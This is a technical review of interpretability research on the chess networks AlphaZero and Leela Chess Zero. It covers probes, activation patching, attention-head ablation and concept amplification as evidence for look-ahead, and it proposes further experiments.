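The findings on the two networks agree most clearly on possible moves. The evidence is convergent because the methods differ, but the agreement is not very surprising, since a network that could not work out where pieces can go would play badly. The way each network computes this information is more distinctive. AlphaZero needs several blocks to build its factors for diagonal moves, whereas the bishop feature in BT4's layer 1 carries information from d3 to h7, four squares away, in one step. The two networks seem to compute similar information in different ways, as one would expect from their designs.

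The two networks' representations of attacked squares match less closely. AlphaZero's factor resembles a count of attackers, whereas the Lc0 feature tracks attacks by one type of piece in one direction. Several of these narrow Lc0 features could together give the same count, but nobody has tested this.

Mate threats and overall evaluation have no counterpart among AlphaZero's described factors, but this is weak evidence that the networks differ. The AlphaZero study used 36 factors per block and could find only broad patterns, while Lin's method has more than 32,000 features per layer, enough to include rare ones. Most of AlphaZero's later factors are also unexplained, and some may concern threats or evaluation.

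The feature for a move's destination is more likely to reflect a real difference between the two networks. BT4's policy head calculates each move's score from what the network stores for the starting square and the destination, and Lin and colleagues found that the influential features are concentrated on those two squares in the deeper layers. AlphaZero's policy head lists every move at its starting square, so collecting the same information at the destination would be less useful.

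The long-term concepts from AlphaZero have no known counterpart in Lc0. The nearest result is BT4's pathway for the knight sacrifice, which combines an open file for a rook, a later threat by the queen and the development of a bishop. It is not an equivalent because the pathway involves many features, while Schut's method looks for a single direction that recurs across positions.

### Why the vectors cannot be matched directly

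Looking for an AlphaZero concept vector in Lc0 would not settle these questions. The vectors have different lengths, since AlphaZero stores 256 numbers per square and BT4 stores 1,024. Even if the lengths matched, the vectors would not be directly comparable, because the order of a network's activations is arbitrary. If someone swapped activations 1 and 2 throughout a network, along with the corresponding weights, it would play exactly as before, but its concept vectors would change.

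What can be compared is how two vectors behave on the same positions:

match = correlation of v_A · z_A(x) with v_L · z_L(x) over many positions x

Here v_A and v_L are the two concept vectors, and z_A(x) and z_L(x) are the activations of AlphaZero and Lc0 for position x. Poupart made a similar comparison of two Lc0 checkpoints, checking whether their features were most active on the same examples. Earlier layers seemed to share more features with the other checkpoint's last layer, but he warns that features active almost everywhere could produce the same result.

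Outsiders can compute z_L(x) for Lc0 but not z_A(x) for AlphaZero, so they could not calculate the match even if DeepMind published every vector. McGrath and colleagues put factor maps online, so a researcher could run Lc0 on the same positions and look for features with similar maps. This partial workaround would cover only the factors and positions that DeepMind chose, and none of Schut's concepts.

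### A test with AlphaZero's puzzles

The puzzles from the grandmaster study would allow a broader test, since each includes a position and AlphaZero's answer. There are about eight puzzles for each of the 13 concepts, or roughly 104 in total if no two players shared a puzzle.

The easier half of the test is checking whether Lc0 chooses AlphaZero's move. A researcher would run several Lc0 networks on every puzzle, with and without search, and record the probability of AlphaZero's move. The networks should include T82, BT4 and an old 20-block convolutional network, which is closest to AlphaZero. Many Lc0 networks also take the seven previous positions as input, so the researcher would have to fill these in the same way for all puzzles or use the altered T82, which ignores them.

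Two strong programs often choose the same move simply because it is best, so agreement alone would be weak evidence that Lc0 and AlphaZero work alike. Stockfish should therefore solve the puzzles too, as a comparison. If an Lc0 network agreed with AlphaZero more often than an equally strong version of Stockfish did, the two networks' similar design or training would be a plausible reason. With only 104 puzzles, however, an agreement rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about nine points in either direction.

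The harder half is to test whether one direction in Lc0's activations separates the chosen lines from the rejected ones for a given concept. The researcher would run both lines through Lc0 and fit a vector as Schut and colleagues did. If the published material doesn't include a rejected line, the researcher could use Lc0's search to find the best line that starts with a different move.

As with Schut's vectors, fitting all eight puzzles would prove nothing, because the vector has far more weights than there are comparisons. The researcher should instead leave out each puzzle in turn, fit the vector on the other seven, and check whether the chosen line also scores higher in the one left out. Across 104 puzzles, guessing would succeed 52 times on average. If the puzzles were independent, guessing would succeed 63 or more times only about 2% of the time.

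A vector could still pass by measuring something general, such as which side is winning, since chosen lines usually lead to better positions. To check this, the researcher could test each concept's vector on the puzzles for the other concepts. If it separated those lines equally well, it would be measuring good play rather than the concept. If it worked mainly on its own puzzles, Lc0's activations would group the positions much as AlphaZero's do, which would be the first evidence that any of Schut's concepts exists outside AlphaZero. The researcher could then add the vector to Lc0's activations, as Lin and colleagues did with their features, and see whether AlphaZero's move became more likely. A failure would be harder to interpret, because seven puzzles may be too few to find the right direction.

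It is unclear whether anyone has tried either half. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* discusses Schut's paper for chess players, and anyone with Lc0 installed could have checked a few of the puzzles without publishing the results.

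## Look-ahead found in Lc0 by intervening on its activations

The mate-in-two pathway that Lin and colleagues traced in BT4 fits an earlier finding about T82, another Lc0 transformer. Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that T82, run without any search, can use information about its own next move (the 3rd, counting the opponent's reply) when it chooses the 1st.

T82's policy head, like BT4's, scores each move using the square where the piece starts and the "target square" where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that T82 also stores information about future moves on those moves' squares. If so, changing the activations on the 3rd move's target square should make T82 less likely to find the 1st move.

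### Choosing the puzzles and the altered positions

The researchers needed positions that are hard to judge without calculating, so they started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated from human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage. Lichess also supplies the best line of play for both sides, and this line had to be at least three moves long.

They then filtered the puzzles with T82 and a much weaker Lc0 network, the convolutional Little Demon 2. It has 390,000 parameters, whereas T82 has 109 million. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

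- Little Demon 2 gave none of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%.
- T82 gave each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple rules of thumb might solve. The second removes those T82 gets wrong, since a network that misses the best line may not represent it. The third keeps only puzzles where the opponent's reply is predictable, because otherwise there would be no single 3rd move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Cruz describes the same set with stricter thresholds, 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply, so the exact cut-offs are uncertain.

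In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The target squares of the three moves are g6, g6 and h4.

Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each position. The researchers' program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if T82's probability for the right move dropped below 10% while Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that clearly improved the player's position, since leaving the opponent's queen open to capture, for example, would make the original move worse for an irrelevant reason. From the remaining candidates, it picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

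Each altered position therefore differs from the original in a detail that is decisive for T82 but hardly affects the weaker network. This focuses the test on what T82 computes beyond simple patterns, which could include look-ahead.

### The square where the 3rd move lands

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. The square where the two positions differ mattered most in the early layers, the 3rd move's target square in the middle layers, and the 1st move's target square in the last layers. The middle-layer result is the evidence for look-ahead. The other two results are unsurprising, since the two inputs differ only at the altered square and the policy head reads the 1st move's score partly from its target square.

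At layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two target squares averaged only 0.55, even though taking the largest effect favours those 61 squares.

The log odds of a move with probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. If its log odds fall by 1.88, its odds become e^−1.88, or about 0.153, and its probability becomes 0.153 / 1.153, or about 13%. A fall of 0.55 instead leaves 37%. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. A move at 90% has odds of 9, and a fall of 1.88 in its log odds leaves 58%.

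The 2nd move's target square showed no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. They also point out that removing the best reply from T82's computation would not make the 1st move look worse, since the attack works at least as well against weaker replies.

The patching result does not show what T82 stores on the 3rd move's target square. The square might matter because of some feature of the current position, such as its distance from the king, rather than because the network represents a move to it. The experiments on attention heads and the probe address this.

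### Attention heads that connect future squares

T82 has 360 attention heads. For each board position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information passes from each square to each square, including itself. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. If all 4,096 weights were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

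They then set only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. The log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than they got by zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, which suggests that L12H12 is only one of several routes for the information.

Another experiment used heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting attention patterns. If the 3rd move brought a rook from d4 to h4, for example, they took the rook heads and set to zero every attention weight that carries information from h4 to other squares, except the one to d4. T82 could then still represent the rook's move, but these heads could no longer compute what the rook would do from h4.

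They ran this test on puzzles whose lines continue beyond the 3rd move, so that that move had consequences left to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces, or the links from a random square, had little effect.

This is probably the strongest of the three lines of evidence, because the effect depends on a piece that usually is not yet on the square. A rule about the current position probably wouldn't need to follow a rook's lines from h4 when no rook stands there. But the network might mark all squares from which a rook would attack the king, as part of a learned mating pattern. Cruz accepts that these methods cannot settle whether T82 plans or matches sophisticated patterns. In both cases, information about a possible later move would affect the choice of the first move.

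### Predicting the 3rd move

The probes applied to AlphaZero add up weighted activations. Jenner and colleagues instead used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares, because L12H12 computes its attention in a similar way. Given the 1st move's target square t, the probe scores each square y as a possible target of the 3rd move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are each a list of 768 numbers that T82 stores for one of the two squares after a given layer. The learned matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the moving piece starts.

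The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe identified the 3rd move's target square with 92% accuracy. On a copy of T82 with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would give 1.6%, so the probe can learn something from the arrangement of the pieces alone. But most of its accuracy depends on what T82 learned in training.

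Even with the patching results, the probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses exactly the information the probe reads. A more direct test would be to edit the activations so that the probe reads a different 3rd move, then check whether T82 changes its 1st move to one that fits the new line.

### Sacrifices and other limits

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Only 47% of the original puzzles have this pattern. Sacrifices are hard for a weak network to find, so the filter probably kept a larger share of the puzzles that contain them.

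When Jenner and colleagues separated the two groups, the effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. Most results still had the same pattern, except that in L12H12, zeroing the link between the two target squares had less effect than zeroing the head's other weights. L12H12 may have another function in these puzzles. The strongest evidence for look-ahead therefore comes from sacrifices.

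The researchers also state that they have no precise description of the algorithm and did not test whether T82 compares different lines. They present the result as an existence proof, so it does not show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary positions. The 2.5% of puzzles that passed the filter does not measure that frequency, because T82 may also look ahead in puzzles that the weaker network can solve.

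### How many moves ahead the effect reaches

Cruz extended the three methods to the 5th and 7th moves and examined how the results depend on the position. He grouped the puzzles by their pattern of target squares, giving each new square the next number. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the 3rd on another, as in the example with g6, g6 and h4. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. He analysed only groups of more than 50 puzzles.

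The effect of patching a later move's square depended mostly on how that move related to the two before it. Cruz writes these patterns with letters, which can stand for any distinct squares.

| Last three moves | What happens | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent takes the piece that has just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
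| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent moves to a new square, then the player captures there | 11233 | Weak |

The effects for the 3rd move follow the same order, largest in type 112 puzzles, then 123, then 122. Cruz infers that T82 handles the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to a pattern of captures wherever it occurs in the line.

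The results for L12H12 partly support this hypothesis. In 112 puzzles, patching the head lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 33%. In some five-move groups, including 11223 and 11234, the head carries information from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's. But in 12334 puzzles it mainly connects the 3rd move with the 1st, whereas the hypothesis predicts a link from the 5th to the 1st. Cruz also derived the hypothesis from the same puzzle groups he uses to support it, so it needs testing on new ones.

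Other heads contribute in other kinds of position. L12H12 has a larger role in lines that end in mate, while L12H17 is more active in longer lines without mate. In three-move puzzles of the 122 and 123 types, no single head has a strong effect. T82 may spread the computation over many heads in those positions, or use less look-ahead.

The evidence for the 7th move is much weaker. Cruz collected 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines and found that patching the 7th move's square had a small effect in most groups. In the group he examined most closely, where only the first two moves share a square, a probe for the 7th move did only slightly better on T82 than on a random network. He therefore places this move near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

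The selection of the seven-move puzzles adds to the doubt. Because such puzzles are scarce, Cruz let the weak network give the 1st move a probability of up to 20% and dropped the requirement that it give the opponent's reply a high probability. He required T82 to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but mentions no such condition for the 5th and 7th. In some of these puzzles, T82 might not find the later moves even from the positions where they are played, and it would then be unlikely to represent them in advance.

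Probing showed that T82's activations contain information about the opponent's moves, but patching gave no clear evidence that T82 uses it. In 12345 puzzles, Cruz could predict the squares of the 2nd and 4th moves from the activations with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no strong effect in any group where they were distinct from the squares of the player's moves. The 4th move was also harder to predict than the 5th. If T82 worked through a line one move at a time, the earlier move should be at least as easy to predict, so T82 may store the opponent's moves in another form or skip some of them.

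### Two lines at once

To test whether T82 represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible continuations, A and B. T82 had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and then at least 70% to one reply and one follow-up in each line. The lines had to have different target squares for the 1st and 3rd moves, and the puzzle's solution could not end in mate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

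Both first moves were worse in the altered positions. Patching the target square of line B's first move consistently raised the log odds of line A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the target square of line B's third move also often raised the log odds of line A's first move, which suggests that T82 was using information about how line B continues.

A's probability can rise without T82 comparing the two lines, because move probabilities must add up to 100% and lowering B's raises A's. Suppose A has 50%, B has 45% and all other moves share 5%. If patching reduces B to 20% and leaves the network's relative preferences among the other moves unchanged, A rises to about 73%. The experiment is better evidence that information about both lines is present and affects the choice than that T82 weighs one outcome against the other.

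Evidence from attention head L12H12 suggests the same. The head carried information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each line, but little between the lines. T82 could therefore score the two first moves separately, with the policy head favouring the higher score, much as Lin and colleagues think BT4 works out different moves in parallel. That would be simpler than a search, in which the result of exploring one line can determine which line to explore next.

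Cruz plots the patching results for four small groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. T82 also clearly preferred one first move in about half to two thirds of the 609 puzzles, so they are imperfect examples of a choice between equally good moves.

Cruz also noticed that, in lines that end in mate, L12H12 tended to connect the squares of the winning moves even when T82 ranked another move higher, so T82 can apparently represent part of a winning line without playing it.

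### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Sandmann and colleagues studied such failures on a larger scale in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised late 2026). They call a puzzle "forgotten" if the logit lens ranks the correct first move highest at some intermediate layer but the final output does not.

They selected difficult, forcing puzzles by the same procedure as Jenner and colleagues, but with the stricter thresholds that Cruz reports. T82 also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the line reached that move. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solves, so T82 often loses a solution in such positions.

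The correct line includes a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct first move is a check in 76.9%. In 68.3%, T82 plays a quiet move instead. Some of the failures are basic, since 45.6% of the correct lines end in mate and about half of those are mates in two.

A move can rank first at an intermediate layer by luck, especially with 15 earlier stages (the input and 14 layers) where this can happen. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The right move already had a low probability in these positions, so they selected altered positions that lowered its log odds by at least 1, instead of requiring its probability to drop below 10%. After they removed puzzles in which the relevant squares overlapped, 5,597 remained for patching.

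The 3rd move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. The researchers patched random squares and set a threshold that only 5% of those patches' effects exceeded. The effect of patching the 3rd move's target square exceeded this threshold in 85.9% of the puzzles. The probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten ones.

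These results show that information about the winning line still affects the small probability T82 gives to the right move, but not that look-ahead produced the intermediate solution. To test whether it did, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which the patching test had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They set selected attention weights to zero and checked how often the move no longer ranked first.

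| Weights set to zero | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| L12H12: the link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st | 29.9% |
| L12H12: all 4,095 other weights | 9.8% |
| L12H12: the strongest other weight | 5.8% |
| L12H12 and L13H3: the same link in both heads | 44.4% |
| L12H12 and L13H3: the strongest other weight in each | 7.5% |

The link is clearly more important than the controls, and L13H3 seems to act partly as a backup for L12H12. In more than half of these puzzles, the network still found the solution with both links removed. Sandmann and colleagues treat the percentages as lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. That is reasonable, but some of these solutions could also come from a simpler pattern that doesn't need the 3rd move.

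### Why the final output loses the solution

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play that overrides the result of look-ahead. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention module, so it usually loses that rank in the final MLP.

Part of their evidence is the late layers' growing preference for safer concepts, which they measured with Stockfish 8's scores. For a concept c, they calculated

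preference = Σ (probability of move m) × (change in c after move m)

If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points.

For each concept, the researchers then found the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the final output's preference for that concept. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions, not puzzles, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while T82 ran. Reducing the weight T82 gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, a larger gain than random directions produced, and recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

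The intervention also solved puzzles that T82 had not solved at any layer. In the general set, it solved 34.4% of these, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. It gained 519 puzzles in total and lost 129 that T82 normally solves. These figures imply that no layer had solved around 240 of the 519. Making T82 more aggressive seems to help with puzzles in general, which is unsurprising because so many solutions are sacrifices. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles still supports an override, and the steering results show that a preference for safety contributes to these failures. However, the 71.7% does not measure how many of the failures that preference causes.

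If the forgotten puzzles had occurred in training, the training target would have favoured the right move. T82 learned to imitate the output of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran Lc0's training search on the puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, and it was the most-visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The researchers think that these positions probably never occurred in training, and that T82 got them wrong by applying a preference that works well in most games to rare cases where it fails.

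Before the right move, the value head estimates the player's chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the move, the estimate rises to 75.6%. Like the policy head, the value head therefore fails to detect the win in advance. An earlier layer could still have detected it, because both heads read the final layer, where the override has already happened. But "solved" refers only to the top-ranked move at an intermediate layer, and there is no evidence that T82 had evaluated the position as won.

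### What is established for T82 and other Lc0 networks

The best-supported claim is that T82 uses information about its own 3rd move when it chooses the 1st in difficult puzzles, especially those with sacrifices. Three interventions support this, and their controls make it unlikely that damaging just any part of the network would have the same effect. The result also holds without the change Jenner and colleagues made so that the network would ignore earlier positions. Sandmann and colleagues mainly used the original T82 with each game's real history, and their probe was 90% accurate on solved puzzles, close to the earlier 92%.

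Both later studies build on the first team's code and use Lichess puzzles filtered with the same weak network, so they are not fully independent replications. A mistake in the shared code or a peculiarity of those puzzles could affect all three studies. The evidence for the 5th move is good in some kinds of position, but so far it comes mainly from Cruz.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to other Lc0 networks. The best evidence is the mate-in-two pathway that Lin and colleagues traced in BT4. It supports the finding, but it is an illustrated case, not an average effect over thousands of puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to four more Lc0 networks, with 10 or 15 layers and different widths, and in all of them found "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions appear at one layer and are lost by a later one. This does not test whether look-ahead produced those solutions.

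Later work on other chess networks does not fill this gap. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) discusses the Lc0 result as related work but studies a different transformer.

Nobody appears to have published a look-ahead test on a convolutional Lc0 network, though unpublished work or forum posts may contain one. Patching by square and the bilinear probe would work on such a network, since it also stores a list of numbers for each square. The experiments on L12H12 and the piece-movement heads would not work, because a purely convolutional network has no attention heads. If it moves information about the 3rd move to the square of the 1st, it must do so another way, such as by passing it between neighbouring squares over several layers.

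## Whether AlphaZero's network looks ahead too

In a 2021 preprint, well before the experiments on Lc0, McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead" inside AlphaZero's network. They based this on one of their probes and on two arguments about why the network would need the ability, but they did not test it by changing activations. Schut and colleagues later changed AlphaZero's activations, but to study a different question.

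### The inference from threatened mates

The probe tests for a threatened mate, meaning that the opponent could give mate at once if the player to move passed. Because the probe's accuracy keeps rising through the later blocks, McGrath and colleagues infer that those blocks process threats further, and that the network models the opponent's possible moves and their consequences as well as the player's own. They also see this modelling of the opponent's moves in the factor from block 3 that counts how many opposing pieces can move to each square.

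The threatened mate would be the 2nd move in the numbering used for Lc0, so the inference is about the opponent's reply. The main Lc0 finding is instead about the player's own next move, the 3rd.

However, a mate threat is a property of the position on the board. Suppose White's king is on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black has a rook on e8 with a clear path to e1. If no white piece can capture on e1 or block on f1, Black threatens mate. A network could recognise this from the arrangement of the pieces, much as it recognises doubled pawns, without representing the rook's move as part of a line of play. Often the best line doesn't contain the mating move, because the player to move prevents it.

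Accuracy rises across blocks partly because convolutions need several blocks to carry information across the board, as McGrath and colleagues note for threats in general. Distance cannot explain the whole rise, because with two convolutions per block, information crosses the board in about four blocks, and the accuracy for mate threats is still rising long after that. But recognising a mate also takes several steps, since the network has to work out which squares the king could flee to and whether any piece could capture the attacker or block the check. A network that computed all this step by step, as a fact about the current position, would produce the same curve as one that looked a move ahead.

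The study also includes concepts based on the moves players made. For eight squares, including d3, e3 and g5, one concept is true if a capture on that square was possible, and another if a capture there was the next move in the game. Comparing the two could separate captures that are available from those that players choose. But the next move is the 1st move, which the policy head has to predict anyway, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of look-ahead. Using the player's move after that as the label would give a probe much closer to the one for T82, and the game database already contains those moves.

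### Why training might produce look-ahead

One of the two arguments starts from AlphaZero's training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For the policy head it is

loss = −Σ π(m) · ln p(m)

where p(m) is the probability the network gives to move m and π(m) is the probability the search gives to it. Suppose the search puts 90% on one move and 10% on another. A network that gives each of them 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one that matches the search has a loss of 0.33. The search arrives at its probabilities by examining later positions, so McGrath and colleagues argue that the loss indirectly pushes the policy head to predict the consequences of its moves.

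This is a good reason to expect look-ahead, but the network could also lower the loss by learning a large collection of patterns that tend to go with good moves. The argument has become somewhat stronger since 2021, because it applies equally to T82, where later researchers did find look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues describe T82's training objective as similar to that of a network trained directly with MCTS. But T82 is only one network, and its design is quite different from AlphaZero's.

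The other argument, from McGrath and colleagues, is that the network must have some minimal form of look-ahead because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. They assume that the search runs to a fixed depth, which is doubtful. By their own account, the search in self-play ran for 800 rounds per move, and the search loop lets some lines grow much longer than others. Schut and colleagues say they ran the search without a depth limit.

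The argument doesn't require the search to stop at a fixed depth. Every round that reaches a new position ends with the network evaluating it, and that position may be in the middle of an exchange. But the argument doesn't show that the network must look ahead, because if it misjudges such a position, later rounds can extend the line past the recapture and correct the average evaluation. The search would be less efficient with a network that can't look ahead, but it could still find the right move.

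The value head's training pushes the network more directly towards looking ahead, because the value head learns to predict the final result of the game, which already reflects any recapture. Here too, a simple rule might be enough, such as valuing a queen less when it is attacked. That rule could explain the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's score.

### Amplifying concepts inside AlphaZero

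The main intervention on AlphaZero's activations in the DeepMind papers is an experiment by Schut and colleagues. They wanted to know whether their concept vectors captured the intended concepts, and whether those concepts affected AlphaZero's choice of move. To "amplify" a concept, they replaced the activations z at one layer with

z̃ = (1 − α) · z + α · β · (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) · v

and let the rest of the network run. Here v is the concept vector, ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the activations move towards the concept. The constant β limits the size of the addition.

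Schut and colleagues took their test positions from the Strategic Test Suite. They used 100 puzzles from each of 14 of its 15 themes, such as open files, knight outposts and recaptures. They counted how often the policy head's top move was among the listed solutions, with and without amplification. They ran this test at layers 18 and 19, the last two of the network's body, and at layer 23 in the policy head.

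Amplifying the vectors raised the number of puzzles solved. The preprint shows the gain only as curves for different values of α, as a percentage of the original score, so going from 60 solved puzzles to 63 would be a 5% gain. The vectors that best separated chosen from rejected lines on held-out data produced the largest gains.

The researchers set the amplification strength β to 0.01 after trying values up to 2 on two of the themes. In the policy head, the validation score was 59.4 at 0.01, 58.6 at 0.1 and 40.3 at 2, so a strong push towards a concept makes AlphaZero play worse. No score is listed without amplification, so these results don't show how large the gain was.

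With β this small, the formula mostly shrinks the original activations. At α = 0.5, it halves them and adds a concept vector only 0.5% as long as the original activation vector. The addition can still matter because the concept vectors are sparse. If all of it went to one of the layer's 16,384 activations, it would raise that activation by about 64% of the typical (root-mean-square) size. But shrinking the activations could also change the preferred move, because the network adds fixed constants in later steps, and these have more influence when the activations are smaller.

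Schut and colleagues describe no control run that only shrinks the activations or adds a random vector. Comparing better and worse vectors partly makes up for this, because both involve the same shrinking. The larger gains from better vectors are therefore fair evidence that the direction itself affects the move.

It is less clear that the effect is specific to the concept. One theme consists of puzzles about advancing the f, g and h pawns. A vector that made these advances more likely in every position would lead AlphaZero to solve more of these puzzles, even if it didn't help AlphaZero recognise when an advance is good. Trying each vector on the puzzles for other themes would test this. The score also appears to cover all 100 puzzles in a theme, including those used to find the vector. The vectors came from lines that AlphaZero's search had chosen in those puzzles, so they may encode some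 of the search's answers.

Even without these problems, the experiment would not show that AlphaZero represents future moves. An "open files" direction can make a rook move more likely without containing any information about what happens after that move. Amplification also adds something to the network, so it can show that later layers respond to a direction, but not that AlphaZero normally needs that direction to find the move, which patching tests by removing information.

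The choice of layers is another reason not to read the result as a test of look-ahead. In T82, the third move's square mattered most in the middle layers. If AlphaZero worked similarly, the chosen layers (18, 19 and 23) would be too late to show look-ahead.

### Lines that come from the search

Schut and colleagues call their main concepts "dynamic" because they extract them from sequences of positions, five or ten moves long. These concepts do not establish that the network plans that far ahead, because MCTS supplies the sequences and the researchers then give the network each position in turn. The activations for the fifth position show how AlphaZero represents that position once it is on the board, not whether the network had any information about it at the start of the line.

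The experiment could test for look-ahead if it used only the activations for the position where the search starts. If a probe could predict the third move of the chosen line from those activations, and did much better than a probe on an untrained network, the trained network would have computed something about that move before the search began.

AlphaZero's games have the same limitation as evidence, because the search helps choose every move. McGrath and colleagues explain long-term planning in terms of the search. As training narrows the policy head's preferences, the search uses fewer rounds on bad moves and can look deeper. For example, 800 rounds are enough to examine every line two moves deep if 20 moves are equally likely in each position, and five moves deep if only three are. AlphaZero can therefore become much better at long plans during training even if its network looks no further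 ahead than before.

### Two meanings of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues write that the AlphaZero studies "do not specifically analyze the potential for search or look-ahead". Taken literally, this claim conflicts with the preprint, which discusses look-ahead in two places and concludes that the network has it.

The sentence accurately describes the experiments. None of the AlphaZero probes predicts a move beyond the next one, and none of the interventions removes information about such a move. Schut and colleagues say that the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues "did not consider search and move sequences". McGrath and colleagues had deliberately set the search aside to study what they call the "intuitive" part of AlphaZero's play.

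The two groups also mean different things by "look-ahead". In the AlphaZero preprint, it means that the network takes account of what the opponent could do next. Jenner and colleagues require that the network represent later moves of the best line and that its output depend on them. The mate-threat probe is reasonably good evidence of look-ahead in the first sense, but it does not establish look-ahead in the second sense, even for a single move.

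### Comparing the claims one by one

| Claim | AlphaZero | Lc0 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about one-move mate threats | Accurate probes | Similar probe results in T30; mate-threat features in BT4 | Direct replication, judged by eye, and convergent evidence |
| The choice of move depends on information about such threats | No test | A few traced positions in BT4 | Untested on AlphaZero |
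| The choice of the 1st move depends on information about the 3rd | No test | Patching, ablation and probes in T82 | Untested on AlphaZero |
| The same holds for the 5th or 7th move | No test without the search | Good evidence for the 5th in some positions, weak for the 7th | Untested on AlphaZero |
| The network uses information about alternative lines | No test without the search | Some evidence in T82, but not that it compares them | Untested on AlphaZero |

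The agreement in the first row is uncertain, because the T30 study may have defined its mate concept differently. It also covers only what the activations contain. AlphaZero may not use that information, just as Cruz found no clear sign that T82 uses the information in its activations about the opponent's moves.

None of the findings in the table conflict. AlphaZero's training target is similar to Leela's, so its network plausibly looks ahead to the 3rd move too, but nobody has published a result for or against this. The claim about alternative lines is the furthest from being tested. Schut and colleagues compare chosen lines with rejected ones, but MCTS found both and chose between them.

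### The patching experiment that DeepMind could run

The method for Lc0 would transfer to AlphaZero with a few changes. DeepMind could start with the public Lichess puzzles that T82 solves and the weak network does not, and keep those that AlphaZero's network also solves without search, so that the two networks' results are directly comparable. The altered copies of these puzzles would need to be checked again on AlphaZero's network, since a change that ruins the best move for T82 may not have the same effect on AlphaZero's output.

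AlphaZero receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, so a pawn added only to the current board would be inconsistent with the history. DeepMind could add the pawn to all eight boards, or retrain the network to use only the current position, as Jenner and colleagues did with T82.

The researchers would then replace the 256 numbers for one square after one block with those from the altered position, and measure how much the log odds of the right move fall. Repeating this for all 64 squares and 20 blocks on up to 22,500 puzzles would take at most 28.8 million runs of the network. AlphaZero uses about as many runs to play 36,000 moves of self-play at 800 rounds of search per move, so this would be a small computation for DeepMind.

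The relevant squares may differ from those in T82. AlphaZero's policy head lists each move only at its starting square, so information about the 3rd move might be there rather than on the target square. DeepMind should test both squares. An effect at the starting square would be harder to interpret, because the piece is usually already there and could matter for other reasons. Patching the squares of the player's other pieces would be a suitable control.

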